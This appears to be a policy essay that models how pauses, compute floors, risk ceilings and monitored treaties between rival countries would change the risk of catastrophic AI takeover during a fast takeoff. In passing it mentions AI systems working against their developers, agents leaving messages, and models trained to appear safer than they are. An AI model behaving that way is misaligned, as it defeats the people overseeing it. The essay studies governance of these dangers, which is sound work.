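In Gan's scenario, a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months, and the last 3 contain three quarters of the total hazard. Compute doubles every six months and better AI speeds up research, so AI takes about 15 months to get through the first half of the capability range and only 3 to get through the second. By the last day the hazard has reached 1.2 a month, and one more month at that level would bring a 70% chance of catastrophe. Danger plausibly rises steeply with capability, but Gan chose how steeply, and no data could have settled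 it.

### One developer stops for a year

The simplest case has only one developer. Gan starts from a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed. Since the risk is P = 1 − exp(−H), H = ln 4 ≈ 1.386.

Suppose the developer stops improving its AI models for 12 months at the start of takeoff, continues its usual safety research, and then resumes the same path. In the model, each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, so a year of it multiplies later hazard by about 0.36.

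- The hazard after the pause is 1.386 × 0.356 ≈ 0.493, which on its own gives a risk of 39%.
- The hazard during the pause is about 0.018, because the developer still has a somewhat dangerous model.
- The total is 0.511, which gives a risk of 40%.

Gan took the 40% risk under a pause as given and chose the productivity of safety research to match it, so this calculation does not show that a pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The 40% figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which had offered it for a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The model is more useful for showing how the result changes when its inputs change.

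How much a pause reduces risk depends heavily on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a stronger pause, in which the developer moves the half of its compute that it had used for capability research into safety research. Researchers then learn about twice as fast, and the risk falls from 75% to 20%. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the risk falls only to 40%, and if it is a quarter as productive, to 54%.

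If safety research yields no useful knowledge, slowing down can do harm, because the developer still takes every dangerous step and spends more time with dangerous models between those steps. In Gan's example, cutting capability research from 50% to 7.7% of compute throughout takeoff would, under this assumption, raise the risk from 75% to about 80%.

A complete stop at the start would lower the risk by about 5 percentage points even if nobody learned anything from it. The developer's stock of compute would keep growing during the stop, so the developer would pass through the most dangerous levels more quickly after restarting. This odd result holds only if a sudden jump in capability is no more dangerous than a slow climb to the same level, which people who worry about overhang would dispute.

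### Adding a rival

Gan then adds a rival country, based on the AI Futures Project's estimates for China. The rival starts six months behind, gets about 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas and models, and needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops. It also gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed. A catastrophe in either country is a catastrophe for both, so the total hazard is the sum of the two countries' hazards.

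| What the two countries do | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months and uses its compute only to serve customers | 71% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months and continues safety research | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

The leader in the race accounts for 67 of the 80 percentage points of catastrophe risk. If it uses a pause only to serve customers, it learns about safety at half its usual speed and the rival overtakes it. A moratorium that sent researchers home would therefore lose most of its value.

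The risk is lower with a rival (29%) than for a single developer (40%) because the pauses differ. In the 40% case, the developer still uses the usual 5% of its compute for safety research, and its stock of compute doesn't grow. In the 29% case, the leader moves its capability researchers' compute into safety, and compute keeps growing. A single developer's risk after that kind of pause is the 20% given above, so having a rival raises the risk from 20% to 29%.

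A 12-month pause by both countries is hardly better than one by the leader alone. An agreement is valuable because it can last longer than the year or so that a leader can reasonably pause alone. The figures for mutual pauses all depend on both countries complying, and rivals that distrust each other might not.

The results also depend on how fast takeoff would be without a pause. If it took 36 months instead of 18, with the same 75% risk for a single developer, a race would carry an 87% risk. Mutual pauses of two and three years would reduce that to 26% and 10%, respectively, which are still large reductions but smaller than in the main scenario. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for takeoff range from 9 to 18 months, depending on the forecaster, but the 90th-percentile estimates range from about 4 years to more than 15.

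### If the rival finishes too

All the figures in the table depend on the assumption that the danger ends for both countries as soon as one of them completes takeoff. Gan suggests that the winner might intervene defensively to stop the rival's project. The winner would need to have its own AI under control and be willing to make the other country stop, even though that country would have nuclear weapons if it were China.

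If the rival also continues until it completes takeoff, the risk in a full-speed race rises from 80% to 99%. The leader finishes while the rival is still short of the most dangerous levels, and the rival must then pass through them with less safety knowledge. A 99% risk corresponds to a total hazard of about 4.6. The leader still contributes 1.39 of this, so the rival contributes more than twice as much.

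The pauses also leave a much higher risk of catastrophe. The risk is 94% instead of 29% with the leader's 12-month pause, and 79% instead of 7% with the 24-month mutual pause. The mutual pause is still worthwhile because it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 1% to 21%. But catastrophe remains likely, and someone who saw only the 7% figure might think two years were enough.

The risk could be much lower if the rival were better at safety. If its safety research were as productive as the leader's, the leader's pause would leave a risk of 62% instead of 94%. If the rival's own research stayed slow but it also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47%. In a full-speed race, the same improvements would lower the risk only from 99% to 94%, because neither country would have much time to learn. A country that pauses alone would therefore be wise to share most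 of what it learns about safety, even with a rival.

Gan also assumes, even for a single developer, that the danger can stop being counted at the end of takeoff, when AI has only just surpassed every human expert. Gan reasons that such an AI, if people still control it, could help them align its successors. That is possible but rather optimistic, and if the danger continues after takeoff, the true risk is higher in every case.

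### Where the 75% comes from

Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project's proposals for pacing AI in the US, where it is the chance of an irreversible AI takeover if takeoff happens at full speed. The project introduced the figure "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. The figure is not an overall forecast, because takeoff might be slower or governments might step in.

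In the same example, the government allows each company a risk of about 1% a month, which the AI Futures Project admits is enormously high. By comparison, the US aviation regulator limits the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour, and a plane crash does far less harm than the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

Most other estimates are lower, and Gan (2026) cites several in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Greenblatt also gave 75% for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10%. Scher and colleagues also cite Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 estimated a 20% chance of catastrophe, and Amodei, who has given a 10 to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale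 of civilisation.

These numbers conflict less than they seem to because they are estimates of different things. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of a reckless takeoff with a 75% risk of catastrophe, and an 80% chance of a careful one with a 5% risk. Their overall estimate is 0.20 × 75% + 0.80 × 5% = 19%, close to Bengio's. Gan similarly argues that the risk estimate should be higher for a full-speed takeoff than for a range of scenarios that includes slower ones.

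Gan also reruns the model with a 25% risk at full speed. The race between two countries then has a 28% chance of catastrophe instead of 80%. For a single developer, a one-year pause reduces the risk from 25% to 10%, assuming it removes the same proportion of the hazard as before. A pause is worth less in this case, but 15 percentage points is still a large reduction for a one-year delay.

### Would a pause leave the frontier to less careful developers?

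Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, arguing in part that less careful rivals would take the lead. If that argument is right, careful developers make everyone less safe when they hold back.

Gan's two-country model partly tests this, because the rival is worse at safety. When the leader pauses for a year but continues safety research, the rival's contribution to the risk falls from 13 percentage points to 10. The rival slows down because it has no new models to copy, and the leader is still ahead when it restarts.

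The objection is stronger against a long slowdown by one country. If the leader uses only 0.85% of its compute for capability research, about the least that keeps it ahead, it takes nearly four years to finish. The overall risk is then 72%, with 59 percentage points coming from the rival. The slowdown makes the leader's own development much safer but reduces the overall risk only a little. Some domestic rules could raise the global risk.

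Gan also considers a case where one company holds back while two others race. If that company cuts its capability research almost to zero, the others reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of their compute, partly because there is less to gain from a race with fewer serious competitors. The risk falls from 75% to 57%. If all three companies made the same cut, it would fall to 6%.

This result is less reassuring than it appears. Gan assumes that each company contributes a third of the hazard, so nearly removing one company from the race would lower the risk to about 61% even if the others did not respond. Gan also assumes that all three have the same safety practices. If the most careful company held back, the benefit would be smaller and the industry might also lose a good example, though the model does not show how much that matters.

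The AI Futures Project thinks the US should slow down even if China does not agree to. It argues that China may follow because it also wants AI to be safe, and that if China doesn't, the US can speed up again when its lead becomes too small. This is sensible as long as the US can see how close China is, but a secret Chinese project could catch up before the US government knew it was time to speed up again.

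### What delay costs

Even if a pause works, people go without useful services, economic growth comes later, and some patients die before AI finds a treatment for them.

Gan estimates the first of these costs for a single developer. In the most cautious plan, the developer uses all its compute for safety research for a year, then develops AI at the original speed while using all its spare compute for safety. The risk falls to 2%, but customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value that AI services would have had over five years. The percentage is fairly small because those services become much more valuable after takeoff, when supply would return to normal.

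Customers lose less under a milder plan, in which the developer stops for seven and a half months, then divides its compute between capability research (21%), safety (40%) and customers (39%). They lose about half the value of their services over two years but only 4.1% over five years, and the risk is 8%. Gan does not measure services and risk on a common scale, so the model can't be used to determine which plan is better.

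The economist Charles Jones asks a broader question in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), which Gan sums up as how much existential risk to accept for the growth that AI could bring. A later paper by Jones asks how much to spend on reducing that risk. The trade-off is easiest to see in a simplified form. Suppose that AI would make life better by a proportion g for everyone who survives it, and that it has a probability p of killing everyone. Building it is worth the gamble if

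(1 − p) × (1 + g) > 1, or p < g / (1 + g)

People should accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 50% if AI made life twice as good, but no more than about 9% if it made life 10% better. The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on how much people gain from being richer. Doubling a comfortable income probably makes someone much less than twice as happy, so even extraordinary growth might justify only a modest risk, though cures for fatal diseases could justify more.

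However, this compares building AI with never building it. A temporary moratorium is much easier to justify than a permanent ban, because people lose only the benefits they would have had during it.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) examines that choice of timing, limited to what its subtitle calls "mundane considerations for existing people". According to Gan, Bostrom weighs the safety gained from an extra month against the danger of spending that month with existing AI. A later pause can be worth more than an early one because stronger models may make safety research more productive. Bostrom also warns that a pause can backfire, for example by creating a compute overhang.

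The restriction to existing people matters. Future generations can wait an extra year for AI without losing much, but many people alive today cannot.

### Which beliefs change the answer

About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of the world's population. To make the case for speed as strong as possible, suppose that advanced AI would end death from every cause as soon as it arrived, and that a catastrophe would kill everyone. During a one-year delay, 0.7% of people would then die who would otherwise have lived. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points.

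The table applies Gan's formula to a one-year pause by a single developer that continues its usual safety research. It shows the reduction in risk in percentage points, so a negative number means the pause raises the risk.

| Risk at full speed | Safety research as productive as Gan assumes | Half as productive | A quarter as productive | Useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35 | 18 | 8.4 | −0.7 |
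| 25% | 15 | 8.8 | 4.7 | −0.4 |
| 5% | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| 1% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Even with these generous assumptions about the benefits of AI, the pause is worthwhile everywhere except in the bottom row and the last column. The decision depends on whether the risk is nearer to 5% or 1%, and on whether a year of safety research achieves anything. It doesn't depend on whether the risk is 25% or 75%, which people constantly argue about.

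Known failures of AI have so far done little lasting damage, and a sceptic could reasonably argue for continuing on the grounds that developers will fix more serious ones as they arise. Someone much more pessimistic could also reasonably argue for continuing, on the grounds that research on today's models will be worthless for controlling superintelligence. But anyone who believes this should not want to build superintelligence at all, so the belief supports a much longer moratorium better than it supports continuing.

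Other values change the threshold. An 80-year-old who had a 5% chance of dying within the year and cared only about surviving would want the pause to reduce the risk by at least 5 percentage points. They should prefer to continue if the risk at full speed is 5%, and to pause if it is 25% and safety research is at least half as productive as Gan assumes. Anyone who cares about future generations should accept a delay for a much smaller reduction, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. The threshold is also lower for people who expect AI to cure only some diseases, and higher for those who think people could live tolerably after losing control of AI.

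If a pause by one country let a much less careful one finish first, the risk might not fall, however productive the research had been. The table's results therefore apply better to an agreement between the leading countries than to a pause by one of them.

The same reasoning limits how long a moratorium should last. In the two-country model, extending a mutual pause from two years to three lowers the risk by about 4 percentage points, but a fourth year lowers it by only 0.8 points, from 2.3% to 1.5%. On the most generous view of AI's benefits, the fourth year of delay does as much harm as 0.7 points of added risk, so it is barely worthwhile. MIRI's drafters think a halt might have to last for decades. At current death rates, about 1.2 billion people would die over 20 years, equal to 15% of the people now alive. Someone who counted only existing people, and expected AI to save all of them,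 could support a 20-year halt only if it cut the risk by more than 15 points, which is impossible if they think the risk is 10% to begin with.

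## Is governance worth more before danger is visible or after?

The means of governing AI, such as chip records, inspectors and legal powers, are worth most if governments put them in place before the danger is visible. A halt to training is probably worth more later, when researchers have more capable models to study, but it can also come too late. In one model of two rival countries, rules that slow the leader near the end of takeoff raise the global risk of catastrophe, while rules that spread the delay over the whole takeoff cut that risk by about half.

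### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that governments can control a new technology fairly easily early on, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

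*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the problem was hopeless. Genus and Stirling list remedies that include making decisions that people can later correct, keeping several technical options open, and preventing any one technology from becoming too entrenched. Collingridge also preferred many small installations to a few huge ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure, as frontier AI does.

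In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson compares the dilemma with four decades of experience and concludes that it is real but less crippling than Collingridge feared. Regulators did well with new technologies that caused familiar kinds of harm, such as air pollution, though usually after a delay. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before governments made manufacturers clean them up. Regulators also did well with nuclear power and aviation, where a few competent organisations run the equipment and engineers can add several layers of protection. They had more trouble with newly discovered kinds of harm and with loosely defined technologies, which Parson says include AI.

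Frontier AI is easier to regulate in one respect, because a few companies train the largest models at large sites and inspectors have few places to visit. It is harder in another, because a model that works against its developers is a new kind of danger, and nobody has decades of operating experience with it. Parson also warns that regulating late works only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. Governments could not undo a permanent loss of control over AI the way they could clean up the damage from cars.

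### A halt, a rule and the capacity to impose one

Governments can act early in three ways, and Collingridge's dilemma affects them unequally. They can halt training, which deprives people of the benefits of better AI while the halt lasts. They can let training continue under a rule, such as a testing requirement. Or they can build the capacity to do either later, by hiring inspectors, recording where chips go and passing laws that give officials the necessary powers.

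The dilemma is worst for a halt, because a government needs strong evidence to justify something so expensive. A rule costs less, but legislators who know little about a danger may aim it at the wrong thing. Building capacity requires the least knowledge of the danger, since the same chip records and inspectors could support many different rules. Barnett and Scher's "off switch" is one proposal for such capacity. Its main drawbacks are that it may never be used or that someone may abuse it.

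The word "early" also causes confusion. Collingridge meant early in the life of a technology, before its harms are known. Researchers who model takeoff use it to mean soon after AI automates software engineering, which may not happen until 2027 or later. A pause at the start of takeoff could therefore begin several years after the first serious incidents and still count as early in those models.

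### Reasons to act before the danger is clear

Forecasters have predicted the overall pace of AI progress fairly well, but they have done worse on particular abilities, such as Claude Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting software flaws. Alaga and Schuett are therefore only partly right to warn in *Coordinated Pausing* that new capabilities can emerge unintentionally and unpredictably as developers scale models up. Even people who see a new behaviour may not understand it, as OpenAI's staff found when the company's agents began leaving messages.

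Another reason to act early is that nobody can recall an open-weight or stolen model. To keep a new capability out of open-weight models, governments have only the three to seven months that open-weight developers usually take to catch up. A developer can still withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, as Anthropic had to do with two models in June 2026.

Institutions also take a long time to build, and Amodei describes political institutions as very slow-moving. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, which is as long as a full-speed takeoff lasts in Gan's scenario. If Congress passed the act on the day AI automated software engineering, most of its protections would take effect as the takeoff ended.

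Governments can act much faster under existing laws, as Anthropic's forced withdrawal showed. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require companies to slow down today with almost no preparation, although preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. The slowness of legislatures is therefore a good reason to pass enabling laws early, but a weaker reason to halt training early.

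Waiting for better information may not help either. According to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), early action based on limited information could prevent a harm that later, better-informed action could not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly notes that early security choices on the internet shaped later problems. The report adds that courts provide oversight even without special rules, because they apply existing law. Prosecutors used such law against Robert Morris, who released a self-copying program onto the early internet in 1988. But courts mostly act after someone has done damage, which is too late for the worst cases.

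### Would a pause in 2023 have been too early?

The best-known argument for waiting is Amodei's, that the models of 2023 were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them. He compares pausing to work on their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and argues that an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk.

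Gan's work on a single developer partly tests this question. In it, a developer that pauses for 12 months at the start of takeoff and moves its research compute into safety cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Starting the pause later is no better, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, because the developer takes dangerous steps while it waits.

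Waiting clearly helps only if it is also true that half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end. The best time to start the pause is then a little over nine months into takeoff. This lowers the risk by 48 percentage points instead of 45, a small gain given that the assumptions favour waiting.

This does not refute Amodei, because Gan's model begins with AI that can already automate software engineering, which GPT-4 was nowhere near doing. Waiting is also favoured by the possibility that safety research has become far more than three times as productive since then, and by the little catastrophic risk the world took in the meantime. Amodei is probably right that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little about controlling advanced AI, even if legislators could have used the time better.

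The same argument is a much weaker reason to keep waiting. Next year's models will always be more informative than this year's, so anyone could repeat the argument every year until the end of takeoff. At some point the added danger must outweigh the added insight, and Amodei thinks that point has come. Many of the people who signed the 2023 letter would say it came earlier, and that Amodei, as the head of an AI company, is not a neutral judge.

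### Early rules and wasted support

Critics of early rules can reasonably point to compute thresholds, which can miss capable models as training methods change. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains part of the reason. Reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 model probably used less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, but greatly improved results. Compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year.

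A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that such a threshold could cover 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028. Regulators would then spend much of their time on models well behind the frontier.

Attempts to regulate other technologies have had similar problems. Parson describes how advances in their methods let scientists easily avoid clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on global AI governance, some early efforts to regulate cyberspace went too far.

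These objections apply mainly to rules that are hard to change. Parson recommends early controls that regulators can tighten, loosen or redirect as they learn more, and would give technical experts more power to decide what the controls cover. This would help with compute thresholds, but it would also move decisions away from elected politicians, as Parson acknowledges.

Some early rules may not need much adjustment. In the cases tested in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a government loses little by fixing each developer's compute shares before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless that research also makes AI more capable. This exception matters because people often can't tell safety research from capabilities research.

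Early calls for a halt could also use up political support that campaigners will need later. So far there is little sign of this. The AI company employees' letter of July 2026 opened with 1,134 signatures, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 a day later. However, signing a letter is easy. An actual halt that voters came to see as pointless might do much more damage to the cause, but no government has tried one, so the effect is unknown.

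### When would extra time help most?

The AI Futures Project would rather slow AI down late in takeoff, when the risks are higher and smarter AI can help with alignment and governance. Its compute floors would reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research. The project sees a drawback in these floors because most of the delay they add would come while AI capabilities are still low.

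The project does not recommend waiting for the perfect moment to slow AI development. A government that plans to act once AI automates software engineering might change its mind, or AI might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that it has reached that one. Starting earlier would set a precedent and give officials practice. Members of the project disagree about whether to begin an aggressive slowdown today: some think it would clearly be good, while others expect it to make little difference or help only slightly. All of them want a moderate trial immediately.

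Whether late delay is best depends largely on how safety research works. Gan tested several rules for a single developer under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. Compute floors lowered the risk in every case, by between 15 and 71 percentage points. The effect of a risk ceiling, which makes a developer slow down enough to keep its monthly risk below a limit, ranged from a 24-point increase in risk to a 74-point decrease.

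Another rule lets developers use only older models for AI research, and its effect ranged from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall. Both the ceiling and this rule cause most of their delay late in takeoff. They work well if stronger models make safety research more productive, as the AI Futures Project expects, or if the danger continues after takeoff.

### How slowing down late can backfire

Adding a rival changes the results a great deal. The table shows what happens in Gan's two-country model when only the leader follows a rule and the rival races. The first three columns assume that the danger ends for both countries as soon as one completes takeoff, and the last assumes that both continue to the end. Some totals differ slightly from the sum of their parts because of rounding.

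| Rule in the leading country | Global risk | From the leader | From the rival | Global risk if both finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; both race | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Only older models may do AI research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| 25% of compute for safety, with no slowdown | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
| Compute floors: 25% for safety, 5% left for capability research | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |

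The risk ceiling fails because it makes the leading country wait when its AI is already very capable, so every month of waiting is dangerous. The rival has no ceiling and keeps advancing until its AI is similarly dangerous, but it knows less about safety. Both countries then run dangerous models at the same time, and the leader takes longer to reach the finish, which would end the danger. Regulators in the leading country might not notice the problem, because if they ignored the rival, they would calculate that the ceiling had reduced their own country's risk from 75% to 65%.

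Compute floors instead put most of the delay early in takeoff. Gan's equations imply that with 5% of compute for capability research, takeoff lasts about 33 months instead of 18, and about 14 of the 15 extra months come in the first half of the capability range. The leader then crosses the more dangerous second half in about four months, compared with three at full speed, so the rival has little time to catch up there. The AI Futures Project criticizes floors for this timing, but it is also why they do well against a rival.

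Timing explains only part of the improvement. Spending 25% of compute on safety without slowing down would cut the risk from 80% to 57%, more than half of the reduction the floors achieve.

The finding that late delay raises the risk also depends on the doubtful assumption that the rival stops once the leader finishes. If the rival continues, the risk is 99% with or without a ceiling, and restricting research to older models lowers it slightly. The model's ceiling is also less flexible than the AI Futures Project's, which the government could relax if China sped up. If takeoff took 36 months at full speed, the leader would do best to pause almost 15 months after takeoff began rather than at the start.

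Compute floors still leave the lowest risk in the table under either assumption about the finish. A country acting alone should therefore probably spread out its delay or take it early. Delaying late makes more sense under an agreement that also slows the rival.

### How long would an agreement last?

An agreement between rivals has to hold even when each side is tempted to cheat. Gan imagines two countries that pause capability research but continue safety research, while each watches the other for a secret programme. If one country cheats, the other must find out and restart its own programme before the cheater catches up.

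The time available for this shrinks during the pause, even though neither country's AI improves. Both keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later has more compute and catches up faster. The country behind would need 12 months to reach the leader's level if it started when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started a year later, and 5.7 months if it started two years later.

Gan gives each outcome a value to work out how much time the countries need. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating without a response is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. A cheater gets 3.2 if the other country doesn't find out in time, and 1.0 if it does. If q is the chance of getting away with it, cheating is no better than complying when

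q × 3.2 + (1 − q) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5, or q ≤ 1.5 / 2.2 ≈ 0.68

Suppose inspectors would find a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country has w months to respond. The chance of getting away with it is then exp(−m × w), so deterrence requires

m × w ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) ≈ 0.383

Inspections also cost each country 27 × m, and the agreement makes each better off by 1.5 compared with a race. Neither will pay more than it gains, so m can be at most 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.0556. The countries therefore need at least 0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.9 months to respond.

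| Months since the pause began | Time to respond (months) | Detection rate needed (per month) | Will both countries pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The response time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, after which at least one country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would hold until month 31.8, by which time a cheater could no longer catch up before the planned end of the 36-month pause. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries could not agree even at the start. If a country needed two months to restart its programme, the agreement would last only until month 10.9.

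Gan invented the values and monitoring costs, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The more general result, that growing compute leaves less time to respond, is more believable. It suggests controlling chips, which MIRI's draft treaty partly does, because in this model the response time would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing. Matching the leader's safety research in both countries would make the agreement more valuable and could extend the response time to month 25.5.

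The minimum level of monitoring also sets a low standard of deterrence, because a cheater would still succeed 68% of the time and only the prospect of a race would discourage it. To reduce the cheater's chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause, inspectors would have to detect cheating at six times the minimum rate, which is far more than either country would pay for in this example.

Waiting could make an agreement harder to reach if the countries become more equal. A rival six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. The two could never start a pause at the original monitoring cost, but they could at half that cost. This gives the US a reason to negotiate while it still has far more compute than China, although China might reasonably prefer to wait.

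### An agreement can also start too early

In the example above, an open race has a 40% risk of catastrophe. When Gan instead uses the 80% risk from the two-country race, an immediate agreement still fails, but now because the leader can't credibly threaten to restart its programme if the other country cheats.

In the model, surviving an evenly matched race is worth 3, and taking part subtracts 0.8. With an 80% risk of catastrophe, restarting is worth 0.20 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2. Letting the cheater go ahead is worth at least 0, even if that is just as dangerous. The leader would therefore rather do nothing, and the other country knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating.

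Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous. After 6.1 months the leader would be willing to restart, so its threat to do so becomes believable. By month 10.4, however, the response time is too short, which leaves only about four months in which the agreement can work.

If the race carries a 28% risk instead, the threat is believable from the start, but avoiding the race is worth less. The countries would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately, or after about five months if monitoring cost half as much.

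The opening date is probably not a reason for governments to put off negotiating. It exists because the leader can respond to cheating only by racing, which might destroy the leader. Sanctions, or the sabotage that Barnett and Scher discuss, could be a more believable threat, though sabotage might start a war. Governments would do better to prepare such responses before signing than to wait for safety research to make a race survivable.

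### What is worth building without a moratorium

Chip records lose the most value when they are delayed. The AI Futures Project wants governments to limit "dark compute" (unmonitored chips outside an agreement) now. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, governments that start keeping records a year later will have four times as much unrecorded compute to look for. Some of those chips will wear out, but better algorithms will make the rest more dangerous.

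Incident reports are also hard to reconstruct later, since companies may not keep the logs and people forget what happened. These reports reduce the ignorance that makes early rules so difficult. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, found far more agents than people had assumed. The AI Futures Project wants companies to share incident details with outsiders and to disclose whether they have trained models to appear safer than they are.

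Evaluators need time inside a company before they can recognise unusual behaviour, so a government that sends in its first evaluators during an emergency will not know what is normal. Amodei wants evaluators to assess a company's training process as well as its finished models, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Evaluators also need earlier measurements for comparison. METR needed data from 2024 and 2025 to estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled.

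A verification device invented in 2028 can work just as well as one invented in 2027, so delay matters only if countries want an agreement before the tools are ready. In that case, the delay could be very expensive. The AI Futures Project expects that unprepared countries might have to shut down most of their AI chips for a while. It recommends work on network taps, which let inspectors monitor data traffic in a data centre, and on hardware changes that would let chips run models for customers but not train them. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement by about 13 months, so research that makes monitoring cheaper could be very valuable.

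Governments could also require more safety research now. The AI Futures Project suggests a trial in which companies use 5 to 20% of their compute for it. Gan estimates the effect of a larger shift that would take compute from customers, mostly early in takeoff, without delaying any capabilities. For a single developer, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk were lower. Customers would lose the equivalent of about two months of service during takeoff. Such a rule doesn't depend on a moratorium, and companies that fear losing their lead have less reason to oppose it.

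The legal power to stop a training run takes time to create and keeps its value until someone needs it. In Gan's scenario, most of the danger comes near the end of takeoff, so a legislature that waits for unmistakable signs will probably act too late. OpenAI can already stop its own computing jobs quickly, but no US official has clear legal authority to halt training across the industry.

Officials could also misuse this power. The AI Futures Project prefers compute rules to risk assessments on this point, because a rule that applies to every company is hard to use to punish one the government dislikes. A law that set out the grounds for a stop in advance, and let companies challenge the order in court, would be harder to abuse than the unpublished framework the White House used in 2026.
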